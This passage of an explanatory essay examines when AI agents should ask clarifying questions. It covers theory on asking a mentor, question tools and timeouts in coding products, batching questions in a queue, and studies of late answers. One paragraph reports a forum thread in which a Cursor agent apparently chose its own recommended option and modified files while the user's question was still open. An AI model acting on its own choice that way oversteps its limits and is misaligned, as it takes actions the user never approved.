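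Even with that assumption, they prove that constant asking is unavoidable in general. If the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks towards zero as the job gets longer, in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to find the safe action in the next.

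Suppose an agent takes a million steps spread evenly over 10,000 sections, with two possible actions in each section. If it asks 1,000 questions, it learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess at random in the rest. Each wrong guess adds at most 1 in 20,000 to the risk, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of getting through safely is roughly 1 in 77,000.

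The agent can do better if the mentor's choices follow a pattern, specifically if they come from a known family of policies that an agent could learn from examples if mistakes did no lasting harm. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give a method under which both the agent's regret and its rate of asking fall towards zero. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor's answers. It occasionally asks at random so that it keeps learning. Otherwise, it picks a policy by weight and searches its recorded answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action that this policy proposes. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks.

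In the donor job, such an agent would probably ask about the first few records marked "R2", treat similar ones the same way, and ask again when it met an "R3". It would need to judge only how unfamiliar a case is, not how bad a mistake would be. The method therefore usefully complements the value-of-information rule, which can fail badly if the agent misses the significance of a step and so underestimates the harm a mistake there would do.

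The rate of asking may fall very slowly, though. The theorem's upper limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where $T$ is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the limit takes 64 times as many steps with one dimension and more than four trillion times as many with ten. An agent may do much better than the limit, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will stop needing to ask within a 40-step job.

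The 2024 analysis deals only with avoiding disaster, which an agent could often do by acting very little. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a similar result for an agent that must also do its job well in an environment its actions can permanently change.

For a real agent, the most doubtful assumption may be that the mentor is always present and replies before the agent has to act. The agent also becomes only about as safe as the mentor. If the manager has forgotten what "R2" means, asking her every time won't protect the families.

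### Question tools in products

Several coding products let their agents stop and ask. Claude Code has a tool called AskUserQuestion, which shows the user a multiple-choice question with two to four options and also lets them type a different answer. Anthropic says that Claude Code passes on typed replies in neutral wording so that Claude will follow them even if the user tells it to wait or to explain first. Developers who build their own agents on Claude can have it draw a preview of each option, which helps with questions about page layouts or colours. According to open-agent-tools-coder's *Source code for oats.tool.question*, an open-source toolkit has two similar tools, one for structured questions with options and a simpler one for a single yes/no question or choice.

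Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines, runs almost every action without a prompt, but questions from the AskUserQuestion tool still reach the user. Anthropic warns developers that approving the tool in advance doesn't suppress these questions either. This makes sense because permission given in advance doesn't supply the user's answer.

The exception is dontAsk mode, meant for locked-down scripts, where Claude Code refuses the call to AskUserQuestion and nobody sees the question. A developer can also remove the tool by accident. Anthropic notes that an agent given a restricted list of tools can't ask clarifying questions unless the list includes AskUserQuestion.

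Claude Code's subagents don't have the tool. If the main agent sends a subagent to read the donor archive and it finds the code "R2", it can't ask the manager what the code means. The main agent sees only the subagent's final result, so the manager will hear about the code only if the subagent mentions it there and the main agent passes it on. When an agent gives work to subagents that can't ask questions, it therefore loses some of the benefit of asking at the unclear step.

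### If nobody is there to answer

The usual objection to mid-task questions is that the person may have left, as the user who wrote to Thariq had. By default, Claude Code's questions stay open until someone answers them. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) describes a setting, available since mid-2026, that closes a question after one, five or ten minutes without input. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then submits any options the user had already selected and tells Claude that the user may be away. Claude proceeds on its own judgment and can ask again later. The timer doesn't run while the terminal reports that its window is in focus, and pressing any key restarts it. LookOut had a similar timeout in 1999. It waited longer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

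A time limit makes sense for questions whose answers save little time. In the example of the two files, the answer was worth 6 minutes. Suppose there is an even chance that the user is at the screen and will reply in a minute, and that otherwise she'll be back in an hour. An agent with no time limit would wait half an hour on average to save those 6 minutes. With a one-minute limit, it gets an answer half the time, which is worth 3 minutes on average. The agent loses an average of half a minute to waiting, and the user half a minute to replying. A five-minute limit would only break even.

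The result is different for the question about "R2" because its answer was worth two hours. By the same arithmetic, waiting as long as necessary leaves a net gain of 89 minutes, compared with 59 minutes for giving up after one minute. Absence is therefore a good reason not to wait for answers that matter little, but a poor one when an answer could prevent serious harm.

Claude Code follows this principle for consent, since permission prompts and plan approvals never time out. It has only one time limit for clarifying questions, so the file and "R2" get the same limit. Tsukuboshi suggests setting a longer limit, or none, for jobs likely to involve important decisions, but this helps only if the user can tell in advance which jobs those are. An agent that could estimate the value of each answer might set a separate limit for each question, much as LookOut did.

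Developers have other ways to handle a user's absence. An application built on Claude can shorten the wait by messaging the user by email, Slack or phone when the agent needs approval. According to Anthropic's developer guide, if the reply may take longer than the program can reasonably keep running, the application can save the session, shut down, and resume when the answer comes. But the agent makes no progress while it waits, even on steps that don't depend on the answer.

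## The case for collecting questions and asking them together

Some of the charity's old records have the code "R2". While the agent waits to hear what the code means, it could import every donor whose record has no code. An agent that does such work loses less time to waiting. By the time it turns to the manager, it may have several questions ready, so she has to interrupt her work on the grant application only once. It may also have fewer questions than it began with, because it has found some of the answers in the files.

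### How a question queue works

A question queue is a list of things the agent doesn't know, with what it has assumed about each one and what it has built on that assumption. A designer could have an agent follow these rules whenever it reaches a gap that it can't fill by looking:

1. Write down the question, the step that raised it and the plausible answers.
2. Choose a provisional assumption and write that down too.
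3. Do the steps that don't depend on the answer. Then go on to steps that do, but only if it would be possible to redo them, and mark everything that rests on the assumption.
4. Before each new step, check whether to send the batch. Send it when a deadline arrives, when the person reaches a natural pause, or when the next step can't be undone and depends on an open question.
5. Before sending, strike out any question that the files or the person's earlier answers have settled in the meantime.
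6. When the answers come, redo the marked work wherever the assumption was wrong.

The provisional assumption should be easy to undo, even if it isn't the most likely guess. An agent that is 80% sure two records describe the same person should still leave them separate for now, because merging them later takes only a second or two, while undoing a wrong merge takes longer.

The last condition in rule 4 keeps the queue from doing serious harm. The agent can guess about duplicates at step 12 and continue, because it keeps the originals. But it can't send the messages at step 40 until it knows what "R2" means, however long the manager has been out. When she comes back, the job is finished except for its last step, and she has a short list of questions to answer.

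An agent should ask a question about the goal immediately instead of saving it for a batch, because nearly every step depends on the answer and the agent can do little without it.

### Lists of questions in current agents

The simplest queue is a list in a text file. Ronacher answers his agent's questions in an editor instead of using plan mode. He feels more in control with a file that he can read and change before the agent acts on it. He can answer the questions in any order, revise an earlier answer after reading a later question, and leave the file open while he checks something.

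Ronacher (2026), in *Pi*, describes a tool that makes it easier to answer several questions together. Pi is a small coding agent whose users are meant to have it write its own extensions, and he had it write a command called /answer. The command picks out all the questions in the agent's last reply and lays them out in an input box. He doesn't like the multiple-choice dialogs that appear when an agent has a question tool, because he prefers ordinary prose with explanations and diagrams between the questions. But answering questions within that prose gets messy. With /answer, he can read the explanations first and then fill in the answers in one place.

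The dialogs he dislikes are also small batches, since Claude can put up to four questions in each. Anthropic lets applications give users the option to dismiss the dialog and type a general reply, which Claude receives instead of separate answers. Snowflake's coding agent has a tool of the same name that also asks multiple-choice questions.

These tools combine questions that come up at the same moment. Four questions interrupt the person only once, but Claude stops working until the answers arrive. To combine a question from step 12 with one from step 25, an agent has to hold the first one and keep working.

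### The donor job in minutes

An example with invented numbers shows when holding a question is worthwhile. Suppose the manager loses 6 minutes to each interruption, because she has to stop and find her place again, and spends 1 minute on each answer. Reviewing a plan takes her 8 minutes, including answering its two questions. Redoing a step takes half a minute, and each of the agent's guesses has a 40% chance of being wrong.

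With plan approval, the agent settles the two early questions during the review and guesses about the duplicates and the code. Assume that the manager looks over the result just before step 40 and notices any wrong guess. If the agent was wrong about duplicates, it redoes steps 12 to 39, which takes 28 × 0.5 = 14 minutes. If it was wrong about "R2", it redoes steps 25 to 39, which takes 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 minutes. The expected total is

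$$8 + 0.4\times 14 + 0.4\times 7.5 = 16.6 \text{ minutes.}$$

(If both guesses were wrong, one pass might put both right, which would bring the total down to 15.4.)

With mid-task questions, the manager gets four separate interruptions and gives four answers, and there is no rework:

$$4\times(6+1) = 28 \text{ minutes.}$$

With batching, the agent asks the two early questions at the start. The manager is already at the screen, so they cost her 2 minutes and no interruption. At step 25 the agent asks the other two together, which costs 6 + 2 = 8 minutes. It has worked on a guess about duplicates from step 12 to step 24, so it may have to redo 13 steps, or 6.5 minutes of work:

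$$2 + 8 + 0.4\times 6.5 = 12.6 \text{ minutes.}$$

Batching does best, mostly because the agent asks two of the questions together at the start. If it asked those two together and then asked each later question as it arose, the questions would take 2 + 7 + 7 = 16 minutes. Batching saves 15.4 minutes over four separate interruptions, and 12 of those come from asking while the manager is still there. Holding the question about duplicates saves only the other 3.4 minutes.

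The ranking changes with the numbers:

| Policy | Original numbers | 1 minute per interruption | Wrong guess at step 12 costs 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval, then guesses | 16.6 | 16.6 | 35 |
| Four separate questions | 28 | 8 | 28 |
| Two at the start, two together at step 25 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 34 |
| Two at the start, each later one at once | 16 | 6 | 16 |

If an interruption takes only 1 minute, batching is barely faster than asking four separate questions (7.6 minutes against 8), and it is slower than asking each later question as soon as it comes up. If a wrong guess at step 12 adds an hour, because the agent has merged records and thrown the originals away, batching takes 2 + 8 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 minutes, while asking as soon as each question comes up still takes 16.

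Holding a question is worthwhile if the expected rework takes less time than the interruption it avoids. If a guess has a 40% chance of being wrong and an interruption takes 6 minutes, the agent should hold the question when a wrong guess would take less than 15 minutes to fix. If each step based on a wrong guess takes half a minute to redo, each step adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 minutes of expected rework, so the agent can hold the question for up to 30 steps. With a 1-minute interruption, the limit is five steps.

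A stricter queue would hold all four questions until step 25. The manager would then spend 6 + 4 = 10 minutes on one interruption, but the agent would have guessed about the goal and the source as well. If each of those guesses affects all 24 steps before the batch, the expected rework is 12.2 minutes, for a total of 22.2 minutes. Fewer interruptions aren't always better, even when each one is time-consuming.

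In these totals, as in the earlier ones, a minute of the agent's time counts the same as a minute of the manager's. If only her minutes counted, plan approval would take 8 and batching 10, but with plan approval she would also have to find the wrong guesses herself, and the 8 minutes don't include time for that. If she missed the guess about "R2", the agent would send the cheerful messages. She would have worked 40 hours to prevent that, so a 40% chance of it is equivalent to 16 hours of work, far more than any difference in the table.

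The sums also leave out the time the agent spends waiting. If the manager took half an hour to notice each of the later questions, an agent that stopped separately for both would wait an hour, while one that asked them together would wait half an hour, or less if it had other work left at step 25.

### How long to hold a question

The agent in this example holds its question until step 25 because another question comes up there. In an ordinary job, it can't know when or whether another question will come up. But it can wait until the person is free, as designers of email alerts proposed two decades ago.

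Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani tested a method called bounded deferral in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005). If a message arrives while the person is busy, the program holds it until they are free or a fixed time limit runs out, whichever comes first. Messages may arrive a little later, but the person is interrupted less often and knows the longest delay to expect.

The method works well only if busy spells are short. Horvitz and colleagues recorded 113 people at Microsoft over three business days. The participants wrote their own rules for what counted as busy, based on activity on their computer and conversation near it. The 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two. The researchers then used logs of a week of email for two employees to calculate how many alerts would have reached them while busy. Holding alerts for up to four minutes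 would have cut the number from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other, though neither employee experienced the delays.

Horvitz and colleagues treat the length of a busy spell as an upper limit on how long a message has to wait. That holds for any single spell, but the average wait can exceed the average spell length because a message is more likely to arrive during a long spell than a short one. Given the spread of spell lengths they report, a message arriving at a random busy moment would wait about 53 seconds on average, which is still a small delay for most questions from an agent.

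A bigger problem is that a moment these rules count as "free" may not be a good time for a question. The manager may stop typing for a minute to think about the next paragraph of her application, and software would record her as free. An agent also usually has much less information about her than Microsoft's software had about its users. The clearest sign that she is available may be that she opens the agent's window or sends it a message, so that is a good time to ask the batched questions.

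The right limit depends on how fast the delay becomes expensive. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, write the expected cost of a limit *t* as

$$W(t)=\bigl(c+f(t)\bigr)\,g(t)+\int_0^t -g'(s)\,f(s)\,ds$$

where *c* is the cost of interrupting a busy person, *f(t)* is the cost of a delay of length *t*, and *g(t)* is the chance that the person is still busy after that time. The first term covers the case in which the limit runs out and the program interrupts. The integral covers the case in which the person becomes free earlier, so that only the delay costs anything. The best policy is always one of three: interrupt now, wait up to some limit, or wait until the person is free.

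If a busy person has the same chance of becoming free in every minute, at a rate λ, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the expected loss from delay grows more slowly than λ*c* per minute. Suppose the manager's busy spells last 10 minutes on average, so λ is 0.1, and an interruption loses 6 minutes, as before. Each minute of waiting then saves 0.6 minutes on average. If the agent takes one step a minute based on its guess about duplicates, each minute adds 0.2 minutes of expected rework, so it should wait. At four steps a minute, each minute adds 0.8 minutes, so it should ask now.

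If delay does harm at a steady rate, the agent should therefore either ask now or wait until she is free, however long that takes. Achloptas and Horvitz show that a fixed limit on waiting is best only if delay does little harm at first and then suddenly a lot. This is often true of agents' jobs. Holding the question about "R2" does the charity very little harm until the agent reaches step 40, so the agent should set its limit at the next step it can't undo rather than at a set time.

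### Asking without stopping

Bounded deferral assumes that delivering a message interrupts the person. An agent could instead post a question where the manager will see it when she next looks, and carry on working. For example, the agent in Cursor's code editor can keep reading files, making edits or running commands while a question is open, and it uses the answer as soon as it arrives, according to Cursor's release notes, *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*.

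*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves, for a simple model, that an agent may have reason to ask earlier if it can work while it waits. In the model, several agents each do one task for the same person, and each lacks one piece of information. In every period, an agent can search the records for that information, do work that doesn't need it, or wait. It can also submit a question, which stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the answer itself and withdraws it. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

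Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, one search would settle whether they do, and the person is available half the time. A period of delay, a notification and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. If it has one unit of other work left, it should ask immediately. If the person is available, the answer arrives while the agent does that work; otherwise, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The person answers 75% of the time instead of 50%, but the agent doesn't have to put off its work to search.

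This counts against holding questions back, at least when posting one barely disturbs the person. But the model leaves out two of the main reasons for a queue. Its agents never act on a guess, so they never have to redo work, and the person in the model gains nothing by answering several questions in one sitting. Wang and colleagues name both as limitations. They also suggest that if a person checks in to answer several questions in one session, the agents should have their questions ready when it starts.

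The model is more directly useful to someone running several agents, because it shows that the best order for answering questions depends on the whole queue, so it can't always be set by having each agent score its own question. One agent might have an urgent question whose answer is probably in the records, while another has a less urgent one whose answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer the urgent one first. If a third question that only the person can answer is also waiting, the person should start with the less urgent one, because the agent with the urgent question can search the records in the meantime and will probably find the answer, leaving the person free for the third.

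Wang and colleagues built a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% lower than that of always asking and 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking. They also tried it with OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol doing four purchasing tasks at a time, and it had the lowest average cost in three of four settings. In the fourth, where the person was always available and searching had a high cost, it tied with always asking. Coordinating the questions therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the person is hard to reach.

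An agent that carries on without an answer can also do more than the person agreed to. In the forum thread *Agent bypassed a question screen and began modifying files*, Dillon_Evertsen describes a June 2026 build of Cursor that asked him a question just before he took a phone call. About ten minutes later, he saw the agent changing files. It had apparently chosen its recommended option while the question was still on the screen. Cursor's staff promised a fix in the next version. In another thread, *Cursor Agent keeps skipping questions in plan mode*, a user who may be managing several sessions at once writes that he never wants the agent to follow its own recommendation until he confirms it.

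A queue makes the agent do what these users complained about, so the agent needs their consent before using one. Listing each assumption as the agent makes it would also help. A user who comes back to "I assumed option B, changed these three files, and can restore them" is better off than one who finds changed files and an open question.

### If one answer changes the next question

Questions asked together can depend on each other. Suppose the agent has to ask three yes/no questions, and each answer determines the next question. A form that covers every case needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 questions, most of which will turn out not to matter. With the invented times from the donor job, 6 minutes per interruption and 1 per answer, the form takes the manager 6 + 7 = 13 minutes. Asking three questions in three separate interruptions takes 3 × (6 + 1) = 21 minutes. Asking the first and following up while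 she's still there takes 6 + 3 = 9 minutes.

The agent should therefore try to ask related questions in one sitting, but not necessarily in one message. Using several messages works only if the agent can produce each new question quickly. If it needs ten minutes of work after each answer, she will have gone back to her application.

Dependence between questions can also be a reason to batch them. Suppose the record of the older Robert Hale carries the code "R2". If the agent asks about the two Hales at step 12, neither it nor the manager has any reason to think about the code. If it waits until step 25, she sees the questions about the Hales and the code on one page. She can explain that "R2" marks donors who have died, and she'll notice that merging the two records could take the living son off the mailing list.

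### Long lists

People may answer the first few questions on a long list carefully and rush through the rest. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence on this in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. They tested agents on customer-service tasks and limited how many times each agent could interrupt, counting a message with several questions as one interruption. But they also had a language model score how hard each message was to read, and it gave worse scores to messages that bundled questions.

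Two annotators then compared pairs of the resulting conversations. When both conversations had the same number of requests, the annotators found the one with less valuable questions more tiring about 74% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted their judgments only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This suggests that less valuable questions tire people more than long ones do. However, the annotators were reading conversations with simulated users and didn't have to answer anything themselves. They also judged how tiring a conversation was, not how careless the answers would be.

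Even a little carelessness could cancel the benefit of batching. In the donor job, holding the question about duplicates saved 3.4 minutes. If a wrong answer about duplicates causes 14 minutes of rework, she would have to be 24 percentage points more likely to get it wrong in a batch to cancel that saving. A wrong answer about "R2" would waste 40 hours, so an increase of about one in 700 would cancel it. The agent should put that question at the top of the list or ask it separately.

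The best way to shorten a list of questions is to remove those the agent doesn't need to ask, and there may be many. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, classified 609 questions from all the models it tested. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. In one typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the site only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The same request succeeded when the agent didn't ask. If the agent had held the question until it had looked at the site, it could have dropped the question.

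Zhang and colleagues built a filter of this kind. Before the agent asks anything, a second call to the same model checks the question against a record of the user's replies and the agent's findings. It approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it. Under the same limit on interruptions, the filter removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike.

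In a shopping test, the filter mistook options listed on a product page for choices the shopper had already made, so it blocked questions the agent needed to ask. The researchers improved the results on three models by requiring an evidence-based reason for each block. Under that rule, the charity's agent would cross "R2" off the list only if it could point to the document that explains the code.

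## Does an answer lose value as the work proceeds?

Batching makes sense only if a late answer is still useful. In the donor job calculation, the manager's ruling on duplicates was as useful at step 25 as at step 12, apart from the time the agent spent redoing 13 steps. Gulati and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested whether real agents can use late answers that well. They gave agents incomplete instructions, supplied the missing information at different points in the work, and counted how often the agents got the job right.

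### The same answer at five different times

The experiment used 84 of the incomplete tasks that Pu and colleagues had built. Of these, 36 came from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools (6 to 20 actions per run); 30 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work (6 to 49 actions); and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code (1 to 121 actions). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 84 tasks, while DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas. Newer models have since replaced all four.

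Each model attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. In one condition it had the full instructions, and in another it never got a missing piece of them. In the other five, the user supplied the missing piece 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through the expected run, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The expected length was the average of three runs with full instructions. The agents had no tool for asking questions, so the experiment measures what an answer is worth, not whether an agent would ask for it.

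The scores are pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. This is higher than the success rate a user would see. An agent that succeeds in 16% of independent attempts has a pass@3 of 0.41, and one that succeeds in 40% has 0.78. In the table, a pair is one task attempted by one model.

| Test and missing piece | Pairs | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
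|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
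| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas (top row), telling the agent the goal 10% of the way through the run raised its score from 0.40 to 0.78, almost as high as with full instructions. At 30%, the score was only 0.50, and from 70% on, the answer made no difference.

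One of these tasks asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without being told which format, the models produced JSON, which is meant for programs. An agent told 10% of the way through that the user wanted CSV, which spreadsheets can open, produced it from the start. When told at the halfway point, two of the three models had already built on JSON and had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, they had all finished the job in the wrong format.

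These runs are so short that "10%" nearly always means after the first action. The result is therefore good evidence for settling the goal before starting, but we can infer little from it about whether an agent on a 40-step job could safely wait until step 4.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful longer, through about half the run. The scores fall less steeply, but they had less far to fall. An answer about an input raised the score by 0.13 at 10% of the run and by 0.03 at 30%, so it had lost about three quarters of its value by then, as had an answer about the goal. The gain stayed at 0.03 until the halfway point, but with 28 pairs, a single pair makes a difference of 0.03.

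There is still good reason to expect inputs to be more forgiving of a late answer, because an agent can often find them itself. In another MCP-Atlas task, the instructions mentioned a customer database without saying which table held the customers. Agents listed the tables, looked at the columns, and eventually found the right one by trial and error. They could not have learned that the user wanted CSV by searching.

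### How much of the work rests on the guess

To explain why timing should matter more for some questions than for others, Gulati and colleagues use a simple model. Let $C_d(t)$ be the agent's commitment at time *t*, meaning the share of its work that depends on the missing piece *d*. They propose that the value of an answer is then at most

$$\mathrm{VOI}_d(t)\le \mathrm{VOI}_d(0)\,\bigl(1-C_d(t)\bigr)$$

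where $\mathrm{VOI}_d(0)$ is what the answer would have been worth at the start. If a quarter of the work is committed, the answer has lost at least a quarter of its value.

The formal definition of commitment counts only the actions taken so far, which makes the bound far too strict. If an agent's first action depends on the goal, all of its work so far is committed, so the formula makes an answer about the goal worthless after one step. This is inconsistent with the 0.78. The bound makes better sense if commitment is the share of the *whole* job that the agent has done on a guess.

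On that reading, the answer to the charity's question about giving history has lost at least a quarter of its value by step 10, because nearly every step depends on it. The answer about "R2" has lost nothing by step 24, because no step has used the code yet. An experiment that supplies answers at fixed percentages of the run mixes questions like the one about "R2", where an answer at 60% is still early, with questions like the one about giving history, where an answer at 25% is already late.

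The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo committed work. If the agent kept the original records and can rebuild the rest, a late answer can be worth nearly as much as an early one, because the only loss is the time spent rebuilding. But an agent can also spoil work that it could have redone. In a TheAgentCompany task, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give its figures in thousands. They tried to rescale the figures they had already written, and sometimes introduced rounding errors that left the report worse than if nobody had told them.

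Gulati and colleagues also estimated how much work an agent wastes when an answer comes late. They counted the actions before the answer that don't appear in runs with full instructions. On TheAgentCompany, the wasted share of the actions before the answer rose steadily from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the run to 9.6% at 30% and 21.7% at 90%. In a 40-step job, that would be about one wasted step if the answer came at step 12 and eight if it came at step 36. On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38% at the first measurement to 53%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the waste grew from 0.7 actions to 10.4. These are upper limits, because they count some helpful actions, such as the search for the customer table, as waste.

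The agents in this experiment didn't know that anything was missing or that a message was coming. An agent that queues a question knows both and can prepare for the answer, so it should lose less from a late answer than these agents did. Nobody seems to have measured how much less.

### Are late answers worse than none?

Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that an agent that delays any kind of clarification past the midpoint of a task does worse than one that never asks. If that were right, the charity's agent should discard its queued questions at step 20 and finish the task using its guesses.

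Their own results don't support this claim. They report 22 scores for answers given at 70% or 90% of the run, across eleven combinations of test and missing piece. Twelve are higher than the score without any answer, four are equal, and six are lower. Three of those six are lower by 0.01, and the largest drop, 0.20, comes from a group of five pairs, so one pair accounts for it. The best evidence for harm is from MCP-Atlas, where answers about missing inputs at 90% scored 0.25, against 0.33 without an answer, a difference of roughly two pairs in 28.

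Late answers helped on SWE-Bench Pro. Even 90% of the way through the run, learning the goal raised the score from 0.46 to 0.71, learning a constraint raised it from 0.56 to 0.68, and learning an input raised it from 0.63 to 0.75. This is likely because the agent can still edit its code until it submits the work. In discussing constraints, Gulati and colleagues say that neither MCP-Atlas nor SWE-Bench Pro shows harm from late answers.

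The kinds of answer also rank in the opposite order on SWE-Bench Pro. An answer about the goal given 90% of the way through the run kept about 60% of the gain it brought at 10%, while an answer about an input kept only a third. I would not base a rule on that either.

Every SWE-Bench Pro task that lacked a goal also lacked something else, so the message supplied both. Some of the repairs were expected to take a single action, so all five answers arrived at the same moment and the curve looks flatter than it should.

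Results on TheAgentCompany don't show whether an answer loses value as the work proceeds, because the tasks were too hard. Even with full instructions, agents scored only 0.20 on the tasks used to test missing goals and 0.29 on those used to test missing inputs, so an answer could help little at any point. They scored zero on the constraint tasks under every condition. The constraint tasks on MCP-Atlas don't show it either, since agents scored 0.12 with or without full instructions.

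The samples are also smaller than the total of 6,000 runs suggests. On MCP-Atlas, the steep fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is a change from 14 successful pairs to 9, and several of those pairs share a task. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that lacked background context did better than agents with full instructions (0.75 against 0.67), which must be noise. Some of the counts are also inconsistent. Eighteen tasks and three models make 54 pairs, and Gulati and colleagues say they assigned each pair to one kind of missing information, but the rows for SWE-Bench Pro total 88.

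The gain was statistically significant only for goals and constraints whose absence made the task fail, and only up to 30% of the way through the run. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a real gain later on.

They also argue that the timing effects depend on the task rather than the model. On TheAgentCompany, the models' scores ranked the tasks and timings in much the same order, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement). But timing hardly mattered on that test, so the agreement may only mean that all three models failed the same tasks. Across all the tests, the correlations were 0.34 to 0.67. The software around the model may matter more than the model. In *AM-Bench* (2026), another test with incomplete tasks, the estimated gain from clarification varied about twice as much between such programs as between models.

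### When the models chose the moment

Gulati and colleagues then gave three of the models a tool for asking the user and ran each 100 times on seven TheAgentCompany tasks. In the instructions, they warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to use the tool to get it.

GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 sessions, on average halfway through, and never more than once per session. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Nearly three quarters of the first questions came between 25% and 50% of the way through the run, which the MCP-Atlas results suggest is late for a question about the goal.

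Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems unfair because every task was missing information and the model asked questions in about half its sessions. Its questions were also specific, such as whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter. Yet it succeeded in only 3% of sessions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked fewer, later and vaguer questions, succeeded in 11%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking less is better, but it does suggest that the timing of questions wasn't the main obstacle on these tasks.

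### Other tests of late information

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment exactly, but Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a close variant in *When Users Change Their Mind*. They took 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map, and changed the requests so that an agent needed a later message from the user to get the right answer. The message arrived 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the way through the task.

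Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also in the PwC study, succeeded in 13% of tasks without the message, 47% when it arrived 20% of the way through the run, and 42% when it arrived 80% of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with late messages than early ones, succeeding in 57% of tasks with a message at the 80% point and 47% with one at the 20% point. All six models did much better with a message at the 80% point than with none. However, the results table repeats some rows for different models, probably by mistake, so the figures for the other four models are less reliable.

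These tasks make late answers easy to use. In one, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. An agent that succeeded entered the new starting point and had the map recalculate both routes. One that failed kept the old starting point and reported times for the wrong trip. Neither lost much work, and the researchers had designed the messages not to invalidate what the agent had done.

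*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a harsher test. It saved a coding agent's state partway through a task and continued from it twice, once undisturbed and once after a change to the code, the tools or the requirements. To score, an agent generally had to succeed both times, and after the change it also had to preserve any earlier work that was still valid. When the change came late in the schedule instead of early, GPT-6 Astra's score fell by 20 percentage points, Claude Fable 5.1's by 15 and Claude Opus 5's by 12. A few open-weight models gained two or three points, but their overall scores were so low that they couldn't have fallen much.

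Among these changes, the closest to an answer to a question was a hidden fact or constraint that came to light during the work. On these, 13 of the 17 systems scored zero across all the timings, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16%. Late information still does harm, even with better models, at least in code that has to keep working while the agent revises it.

Late information can hurt an agent's performance even before the agent has acted. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) changed mathematics and programming problems while models were still reasoning about them. Performance dropped by up to 60% when the update came late. The commitment bound leaves out this loss because the models had not yet taken any action that depended on the old information.

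All these percentages are only a rough guide to an agent's progress. *DynaRev* (2026), a test of web agents whose goals change, delivers each change when the agent reaches a particular milestone. On a subset of tasks, the first milestone came 57% of the way through on average, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points, so two agents at "50%" may be at quite different stages of the task.

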